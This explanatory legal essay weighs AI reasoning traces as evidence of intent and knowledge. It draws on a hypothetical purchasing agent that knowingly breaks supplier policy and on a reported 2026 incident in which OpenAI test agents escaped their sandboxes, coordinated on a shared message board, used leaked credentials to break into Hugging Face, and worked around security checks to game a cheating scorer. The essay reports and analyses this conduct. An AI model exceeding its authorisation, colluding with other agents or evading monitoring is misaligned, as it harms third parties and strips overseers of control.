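# AI reasoning traces as evidence of intent and knowledge in liability cases

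## Mental states in liability law and what a reasoning trace records

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text an AI model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. AI agents, which are models that can use tools to act over many steps, usually write such text before they send a payment or change a file, and some of it ends up in a log. When an AI agent causes harm, a claimant, prosecutor or regulator may offer the log as evidence that someone intended the harm, knew of it or was careless about it.

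In a hypothetical case, a company that rents out electric bicycles uses an AI agent to buy spare parts. Company policy allows payments only to suppliers whose batteries have passed a fire test. One Tuesday stock runs low, and the agent writes in its trace: "This supplier is not on the approved list, so the payment breaks purchasing policy. Approved suppliers cannot deliver before Friday. Proceeding." It pays the supplier $18,400. Six weeks later, one of the new batteries catches fire while charging and burns a renter. Nobody opens the log file containing the trace until the renter sues and her lawyers ask for it.

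### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability and generative AI, explains that a crime usually requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, or mens rea. The best-known American definitions of mens rea come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have drawn on. The code defines four grades of culpability, and the prosecution must prove the required grade for each material element of the offence: the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. This matters for the batteries because a person may know about one element, such as the payment, but not another, such as the supplier's status or the fire.

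A person acts purposely towards a result when causing it is that person's "conscious object". Nobody at the rental company wanted the renter hurt, and nothing in the trace suggests that aim either. If the trace is read as a statement of aims, the aim was to get stock before Friday, and the breach of policy was a drawback of doing so.

Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or, for a result, that it is "practically certain" to follow. If a human purchasing clerk had written "not on the approved list", the note would come close to a confession of knowledge about the supplier. It would not show that the clerk knew a fire was practically certain, since most untested batteries never burn anyone. The Code also treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not.

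Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Suppose the operations manager had seen the purchasing agent skip the approved list twice in the spring, understood that the list existed to prevent fires, and left the agent's payment access unchanged. A prosecutor would examine that decision closely. Tuesday's trace would add little evidence of her mental state, because she never saw it.

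Negligence, the lowest grade, requires no awareness of the risk. It applies when a person should have perceived the risk and failing to do so was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. A person might be negligent if they gave software the power to buy safety-critical parts and never checked what it did.

Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a lower one, and if a statute specifies no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. The Code also makes ignorance of the law irrelevant in most cases. The remark that the payment "breaks purchasing policy" therefore matters for the facts it reveals about the supplier. It is not an admission of a crime, because a company's purchasing policy is not a criminal statute.

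All four definitions assume a person. The Code defines "person" to cover human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, and it defines an "act" as a bodily movement. An AI agent fits neither definition, so each application above had to attribute the mental state to a clerk or a manager.

### What civil claims require

The renter is more likely to bring a civil claim than to see a prosecution, and civil claims differ widely in how much they depend on anyone's state of mind.

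Fraud depends heavily on the defendant's mental state. If the rental company's website had falsely promised fire-tested batteries, the renter would have to prove scienter, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Supreme Court described the standard in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), where pharmacies had reported their full retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as "usual and customary" while selling at a discount. The case arose under the False Claims Act, but the Court found that the Act's definition of scienter, which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and recklessness, largely tracks the common law of fraud. The pharmacies argued that the phrase "usual and customary" was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The justices unanimously held that this was not a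 complete defense, because the test is what the defendant itself believed when it submitted the claim rather than afterwards. That timing could decide the rental company's case, because a log that its staff first read during the lawsuit is not evidence of what they thought when they wrote the website.

Ordinary negligence requires no particular state of mind. The renter must show that the company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and so caused her injury. She doesn't have to show that the negligence was "gross", as criminal law requires. The company can lose even if its managers sincerely trusted their controls. The trace helps the renter indirectly by suggesting that a cheap precaution, such as an automatic block on payments to unlisted suppliers, would have stopped the purchase.

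Strict product liability goes further and, in its purest form, applies regardless of how much care was taken. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law reproduced in Open Casebook, a product is defective if it has a manufacturing defect, a defective design or inadequate instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect counts "even though all possible care was exercised". The claimant still has to prove damage and causation, and an injury alone does not establish a defect. The casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bike shop in a car with no known defect.

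The battery is plainly a product, but it is less certain that the purchasing agent is one. *The Phantom Agent*, by the legal scholars Gervais and Nay, reports that courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which largely ruled out strict liability, but that in recent AI cases they have begun to analyse product design and foreseeable use. A claim of defective design also revives part of the negligence inquiry, because the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

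Mental state matters again for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. In *Smith v. Wade* (1983) the Supreme Court quoted the usual formula, which reserves them for outrageous conduct stemming from an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". LSU Law's *Punitive Damages* explains that inadvertence, mistakes and errors of judgment are not enough. States add their own requirements. California's *Civil Code section 3294* requires the claimant to prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice there includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporate employer, an officer, director or managing agent must also have had the culpable knowledge, authorised the conduct or committed the act. On the facts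 so far, the renter has a respectable negligence claim but a poor claim for punitive damages, because the software alone produced the incriminating sentence.

### How courts find a state of mind

Courts rarely have direct access to anyone's thoughts. The Sixth Circuit's *Defining the Crime and Related Matters*, a chapter of model jury instructions for federal criminal trials in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, has the judge explain that a state of mind ordinarily cannot be proved directly, "because no one can read another person's mind". Jurors infer it from what the defendant said and did and from the surrounding circumstances, and they may also consider the natural and probable results of what the defendant knowingly did.

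Contract law relies even more on outward signs. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who signed a paper selling his farm later insisted he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer.

Much of the evidence about knowledge consists of warnings and what people did after receiving them. Just Security describes several such cases. Before Marjorie Knoller's two dogs killed a neighbour, several people had warned her that they were dangerous, and there had been about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. The California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering another person's life was enough for the implied malice that second-degree murder requires. After a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three people died, Indiana prosecutors similarly argued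 that Ford executives had known of the design flaw and put cost first. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who investigators had found was distracted by a streaming device.

The Tempe decision is the closest of these to the rental company's position, and it should worry whoever was supposed to supervise the purchasing agent. But the law still sharply distinguishes inattention from knowledge. The Sixth Circuit's instruction on deliberate ignorance, also called wilful blindness, lets jurors treat a defendant as knowing a fact only if he was aware of a high probability of it and deliberately closed his eyes. Carelessness or foolishness is not enough. Jurors could therefore treat a manager as knowing about unapproved suppliers if she stopped opening the log because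 she expected to find them there, but not if she simply never got round to opening it.

A reasoning trace looks like unusual evidence because it seems to be a written record of the thinking itself, made at the time and before anyone expected a lawsuit. How accurate that impression is depends on where the text comes from.

### How a model produces a trace, and who holds it

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on those before it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers train models to write at length before they act. In the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which works as a kind of scratch memory. A model therefore has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. On easier tasks, which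 probably include making a routine payment, it may do so only out of habit.

Training also affects what a trace contains. During the reinforcement learning stage, developers typically reward a model based on its final answer, not its reasoning, so the trace can contain things the model is trained to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues list phrases from the traces of misbehaving models that would be useful to a lawyer, including "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The researchers also warn that traces represent the model's computation incompletely, and can show harmless-looking reasoning while omitting the reasoning that matters.

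An AI agent writes its reasoning in stages. OpenAI's current documentation describes models that reason before and between tool calls, which are instructions to outside software such as a payment system. A single response can involve from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 carry forward the visible conversation but not the reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models carry forward both. If the purchasing agent had noted the missing fire test on Monday and paid on Tuesday, a court would need to know whether the model still had Monday's reasoning available when it paid before treating the note as evidence of what it knew then.

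Four kinds of record may survive, and they are easy to confuse.

| Record | In the battery case | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Everything the model wrote before paying | The developer, if it keeps a copy; the deployer, if it runs the model on its own machines |
| Summary | A shorter version, with or without the remark about policy | The deployer, if it has summaries switched on |
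| Tool calls | The payment instruction: supplier, amount, time | The deployer, and in part its bank |
| Final message | "Order placed, delivery Thursday" | The deployer and whoever received the message |

The deployer is the company that puts the AI agent to work, here the rental firm, and the developer is the company that trained the model. The big commercial services do not give the deployer the model's raw reasoning text. OpenAI supplies only a summary, and only to customers who opt in. According to Anthropic's documentation, the visible "thinking" text is always a summary of the raw chain of thought, and a setting controls whether the customer receives even that. If the rental firm used either service, a summariser wrote the damning sentence in its log, and the model's own text may have been longer, less certain or otherwise different.

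Customers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which they cannot read. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy, which the customer sends back unchanged so that the model can continue where it stopped. OpenAI does something similar for customers who turn storage off or use its Zero Data Retention option. Such a customer may hold the only complete copy of a trace and be unable to decrypt it, though the developer presumably could. If the customer deletes the encrypted block, no copy of the text may be left.

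Encryption gives some protection against forgery, since altered blocks produce an error. But at least in the spring of 2026, it did not tie a block to its original conversation. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which unaltered blocks from one OpenAI or Anthropic account worked in a session on a different account. OpenAI's documentation now states that its service removes reasoning from another organisation and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, also removes reasoning if the customer has edited the conversation before it.

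### Four things a trace might prove

Lawyers could put the purchasing agent's sentence to four uses, and each needs different supporting facts.

The boldest use of the trace is to offer it as proof of the AI agent's own aim, on the argument that the software recognised the rule and put delivery ahead of it. This requires a legal rule that gives weight to the aims of a non-person. It also requires confidence that the written reasons produced the payment. Researchers call this property faithfulness and test it by experiment. Conduct can also support the inference. Gervais and Nay ran fifty trials in which an AI agent had to build server software while they broke its environment in various ways, and they logged its reasoning and actions. The agent never switched to a different goal. They compare this to the persistence from which criminal courts infer purpose in people, though they do not claim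 that the system desired anything.

A second use of the trace is to show what the company knew. If a human clerk had written the sentence, the renter could invoke imputation, the rule that a legal agent's knowledge counts as the knowledge of the principal (the person or company the agent acts for). Courts already convict corporations by attributing an employee's mental state to them or by combining what several employees knew. Lawyers disagree about whether information held by software doing the clerk's job counts as the company's knowledge in the same way.

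The trace might instead show what particular people were told. Suppose the company ran a monitor, a program that reads traces and flags suspicious ones, and the monitor emailed the sentence to the operations manager on Wednesday morning, six weeks before the fire. She would then have had notice, meaning information that should have prompted her to act. For this purpose it hardly matters whether the sentence was a faithful account of the model's reasons, because anyone who read it had cause to look at the batteries. In the original case nobody received the sentence, so the renter would have to argue about why nobody was reading the traces.

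Finally, the sentence could be evidence of a product defect. An AI agent that can identify a safety rule, write that it is about to break the rule and then complete the payment arguably has a faulty design, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. The trace would help show what went wrong, as a flight recorder does after a crash. An engineer would want to rerun the purchase with unlisted suppliers blocked to see whether the same thing happens.

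Commentators disagree about which of these uses is legitimate. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin wrote in 2024 that AI programs are like agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm. On that view, a trace can't prove the software's intent because it has none, and the case depends on whether people behaved reasonably. Gervais and Nay think those who deny that AI has intent underestimate how often the law already constructs or imputes it. They would let courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes, while keeping the humans and companies behind it responsible. Others would ignore the machine's aims and use traces to establish what people learned or chose not to learn.

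## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the legal claims that followed

The battery fire is hypothetical, but a real and much larger case arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI kept the text. In August, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published extracts, and several lawsuits followed.

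### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task, the agent gets a program with a specified weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. For these tests, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them.

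Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass. All the sandboxes got software from a shared store called Artifactory, and agents found they could use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

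In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

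The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but after reading the academic paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had. The mistake changes little legally, since someone who breaks into an office to find a document still intends the break-in even if the document turns out to be useless.

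On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluations after an alert on 19 July, connected the two events the following day, and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

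### What the agents wrote

The first press accounts portrayed the AI as lacking knowledge or bad intent, but nobody had yet published its reasoning. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's own analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The extracts that came out on 26 August are hard to reconcile with that account. One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue." Another described the group as attacking a third party with a leaked credential. It wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and a few words later, "Yet goal solution." A third wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

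Some agents stopped at the same point. One looked at the message board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." Others objected to particular steps. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Another agent, which planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems, wrote that it should do no "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent called this "GO authorization" and went ahead.

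Wijk and colleagues report that agents "often" wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and that they found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. They based this on automated scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, which are good evidence that some agents had this awareness but weak evidence about all 700 attackers. They had much more data on participation. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% joined in, and ethical doubts, when agents expressed them, rarely limited what they did. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried to.

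An agent's attempts to evade security may be stronger evidence of knowledge than the moral vocabulary in its reasoning. The investigators found that agents wrote frequently about getting past automated security checks, both at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, but very little about hiding from people. If a human intruder had worked around a lock, a juror would infer that he knew he wasn't allowed in, whatever he had written about ethics.

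### How the investigators read 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' raw reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. This was too much to read in six days, so the investigators used AI agents for most of the reading and checked selected passages by hand.

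Those reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that the reading agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its reasoning look better than it was. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. I expect a defence lawyer to begin with these weaknesses, and a claimant's lawyer to answer that the meaning of the quoted passages is clear once a human has read them in context.

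Most transcripts also lack a small part of the agent's activity, and they have no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. About 7% of the transcripts contain passages that agents falsified, apparently as small tests of the automated scorer. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors.

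The public has seen far less than the investigators did. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it limited them to thirty passages of raw reasoning. They paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. A lawyer who wants to argue about an agent's exact words would still need the originals for most of the quotations now in circulation.

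### What OpenAI's staff had seen

The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had responded to earlier warning signs, because that was outside the agreed scope. The evidence about what people knew therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

By its account, the first sighting came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

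A week later the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with new restrictions and told its developer about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again on 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, though colleagues had identified it on 27 June.

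Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded in its blog post that, in hindsight, some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could" in the technical report it published the same day. "Should" is closer to the language of negligence, so a claimant will presumably quote the blog post.

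None of these warnings came from anyone reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI ran monitors on the traces from many of its training runs and from most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It now believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour. It still suggests that the warning was in text that the company stored and could have scanned.

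OpenAI's staff reviewed these traces after the intrusion. Like the rental company's unread log, the passages therefore can't show what anyone at the company believed on the relevant date, 7 July, when the evaluations restarted. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July can show this because people received them.

Since the incident, OpenAI has connected its monitors to a system that pages staff. It expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In a repeat of the incident, a trace like "We should continue" might therefore reach a named engineer while the attack was still under way.

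### Intention under federal hacking law

The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its most familiar provision punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and so obtains information. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to spare people who enter a system by mistake or through carelessness. A victim with sufficient losses can also sue under the Act.

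Intent is easiest to prove when a person tells an AI agent to break into a particular company. The person intends the access and uses the agent to get it, so a prosecutor would need the trace only to confirm the instructions. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI gave such an instruction. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins explained that the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

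The closest old precedent is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines around the country. He argued that he had never intended the damage, but the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the statute required intent only for the unauthorised access, not for the damage.

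A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI acted much as Morris did when it launched tens of thousands of agents whose job was to hack. But Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no right to use, while OpenAI directed its agents at test programs it had set up for the purpose and told them to use one specified weakness. On the published evidence, its employees intended the agents to hack those test programs, not Hugging Face. A civil claimant faces a further obstacle because the Act's civil provision does not allow suits for negligent software design.

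The agents' remarks, like the note about the unlisted battery supplier, would be very damaging if a human had written them. A court could use them against OpenAI only if it accepted that software can hold the intention the Act requires, and then treated that intention as the company's. The Act defines "person" to include corporations and any "legal or other entity", but an AI agent has no recognised legal existence of its own, and the definition was not written with software in mind. Courts normally attribute even a human employee's crime to the company only if the employee acted within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

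A prosecutor who relied on the traces in this case would also give the defence its best evidence, because the sentences that best show an agent's awareness also show it leaving the task that OpenAI had set. "The user only authorizes target server" is evidence that the agent knew it lacked permission, and equally good evidence that OpenAI never gave it any. That defence would not necessarily succeed, since a company can be liable for an employee who ignored its instructions.

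Knowledge is also hard to attribute to a particular agent. One agent found the credentials, others ran the commands, and still others wrote the doubts that people now quote. The same model produced both "We won't" and "We should continue". If each run counts separately, a prosecutor would have to show that the agent that wrote an incriminating passage then made an unauthorised access. If the knowledge belongs to the model, or to the group on the message board, the prosecutor would not need to show this, but the court would need a reason to treat hundreds of separate runs as a single mind.

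The wording also needs careful reading, because an agent that writes "outside intended scope" is describing the limits of its assignment, while the statute concerns permission to enter the computer, which was Hugging Face's to give. The two overlap in the passage about the leaked credential, where the agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". They differ in the case of the agent that took another agent's "GO" for authorisation. A human who honestly believed that the owner had let him in might lack the necessary intent, but a go-ahead from a fellow intruder is a much weaker excuse, and the agent had correctly identified the problem before the go-ahead arrived.

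### Knowledge under California Penal Code section 502

California's hacking statute is more favorable to claimants. Section 502 covers a person who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. It requires knowledge rather than intention, and as under the Model Penal Code, the defendant must be aware of the facts but need not know the law. The section also covers a defendant who caused the access without carrying it out personally.

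For OpenAI's employees, the question is what they knew when they restarted the evaluations. They knew that agents had taken over an internal system, and some knew that agents had been communicating and had reached the internet. No published evidence shows that anyone knew agents would enter Hugging Face, or any other outside company, without permission. The employees had just repaired the flaws they had found, which suggests they expected the restart to be safe. A claimant would have to argue that they knew enough, or that they were wilfully blind to the rest.

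*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) involved stronger evidence. Power's website used software to access Facebook accounts with the users' consent. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under both the federal Act and section 502 for the access that followed, because Facebook had told the people in charge that they no longer had permission. OpenAI had received no comparable notice before the July attack.

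The other approach relies on the agents' own knowledge, and it faces the same obstacle as under federal law. Section 502 contains one attribution rule, which in civil suits treats a child's hacking as the conduct of the parent or guardian with custody, but it has no equivalent for software.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, also helps claimants. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But it does not obviously relieve claimants of proving the other elements of their claim. If section 502 requires knowing access, they must still prove that somebody knew. OpenAI could accept responsibility for what its agents did and still deny that anyone whose knowledge counts had the necessary knowledge.

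### LASST's lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first of the lawsuits described here in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The second allegation survives even if a court rejects the idea that agents can know things.

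The complaint relies on reasoning traces at second hand. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST cites the METR report for the claim that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". The quoted phrase is the investigators' summary of what they had read. LASST also cites an agent that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". In OpenAI's blog post, that agent's next sentence is "We should not", and OpenAI presents it as one of the agents that walked away. The passage helps to show that the nature of the attack was obvious from the message board, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent which attacked Hugging Face knew what it was doing.

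As for human conduct, LASST points out that OpenAI chose to run the agents without its usual cyber safeguards and restarted the evaluations two days after taking the compromised Artifactory offline. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the theory as OpenAI knowing that hundreds of rogue agents were running amok. The technical report supports the narrower claim that different employees knew different parts of what was happening and that responders thought they had fixed the problem.

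The case may never produce a ruling on these questions, because LASST may not be entitled to sue. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue, and LASST is neither. It has instead sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant rely on a violation of another statute, but only if the claimant has itself lost money or property. As its loss, LASST cites the "dozens of hours" that its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where the state's Supreme Court held that staff time an organisation spends responding to an unfair practice can count as such a loss, provided the time was not simply spent preparing the lawsuit. Hugging Face would have no difficulty showing that it was entitled to sue, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer,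 told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face had not acted.

LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The court would again have to decide whose knowledge counted before it could find a breach. An OpenAI spokesperson called the intrusion "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

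### The FTC inquiry and the November lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers, as Bot Mutiny noted. The agency does not generally have to prove that a company meant to mislead or injure anyone. Traces could help the agency check what a company had told the public about its controls, without any argument about what the software intended.

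Two further complaints reached the San Francisco court in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Three other groups joined it, and LASST is one of the lawyers. The complaint opens with the July intrusion and adds later episodes, including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The claimants say that in these events models "acted without human intervention". This wording conveys the danger, but it makes it harder to show that a human knew of any particular intrusion.

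The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* avoids the difficulty by applying the word "knowingly" to OpenAI's decision to develop advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" the signs that its agents had escaped. Since a company can miss signs that nobody there saw, the state could win without proving that anyone at OpenAI understood what the agents were doing. On this theory, the traces can show what a monitor would have found if OpenAI had been running one, without having to prove that the software had a guilty mind.

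## The view that AI has no intentions and the law should judge people's conduct

California's Attorney General built the state's case on what people at OpenAI decided, not on what the agents intended. The best-known academic argument for this approach, Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), predates the intrusion. Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They warn that if liability depends on intention, the use of AI might escape liability altogether. They would therefore judge the conduct of the people and organisations that design, train and use the software, including their choice to use it at all.

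On this view, an incriminating sentence in a trace is a machine's output, like a gauge reading, but it may still be useful evidence.

### Ascribed intentions and objective standards

Ayres and Balkin borrow two methods that courts already use for people and for corporations, which have no single mind.

One approach Ayres and Balkin describe is to ascribe an intention to the actor, whatever it actually had in mind. Their example comes from intentional torts, the civil wrongs that require intent. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the law treats a person who acts knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain as having desired it. They would extend this to software and presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. A court could then presume, without needing the trace, that the bicycle company's purchasing agent intended to pay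 an unapproved supplier, because that was a foreseeable result of letting it pay anyone.

The Restatement's version of the old rule depends on what the actor knew, and software without intentions presumably has no knowledge in that sense either. Ayres and Balkin replace knowledge with foreseeability, which is normally a test for negligence. This stretches the rule further than it first appears, because the machine's "intention" would in effect be a conclusion about what a reasonable person could have predicted. Gervais and Nay, by contrast, would let a court weigh the agent's own conduct before calling it intentional.

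The other method is to ignore intention and hold people to an objective standard of conduct, as negligence law does. Ayres and Balkin illustrate it with defamation. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. They compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research a subject before it publishes. The model's designers would have to take reasonable care in choosing training material, filter harmful output, test for problems, keep the system up to date and warn users about any problems that remained.

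A claimant can still lose under an objective standard. Ayres and Balkin mention the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. The court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

People are still responsible for their own intentions. If someone writes a prompt to obtain defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, Ayres and Balkin would treat that as actual malice. When a company uses software to do the work of a fiduciary, such as a financial adviser who must put the client first, they would require the highest level of care, just as if a human did the work.

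Ayres and Balkin base their justification on why the law considers states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making online threats, a state must show that the speaker had some understanding of the words' threatening character. The Court feared that people would otherwise censor their own lawful speech to avoid legal risk. Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

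That is true, but people, not software, pay damages or go to prison, and the threat of liability can chill them. A small developer might withhold a useful model because it could not predict what a jury would call reasonable. Manufacturers of physical products have long lived with this uncertainty, so the argument for judging people's conduct is persuasive for compensation. It is less persuasive for criminal punishment, and both applications that Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, are civil.

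### Software as an instrument

The law of agency also supports this view. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, states in its commentary on section 1.04 that a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent. Programs are, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If one malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty instrument.

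Treating the purchasing agent like a forklift would both hurt and help the rental company. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who abandoned the job to pursue his own project, but the company could not use that defense for a piece of equipment. On the other hand, a forklift has no knowledge to attribute to its owner, so the renter could not use the trace to show what the company knew through its agent. And if a forklift fails despite careful maintenance, its owner may owe nothing in negligence.

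Ayres and Balkin use agency law more loosely. They call AI programs "like agents" and compare the user's responsibility to respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers pay for torts their employees commit at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies a weakness in such arguments. The rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, so if software cannot commit one, the employer is not liable under it. Ayres and Balkin could avoid this problem by ascribing the necessary intention to the program. They also propose suing the company for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the software, which would be simpler because it requires no wrongdoing on the software's part.

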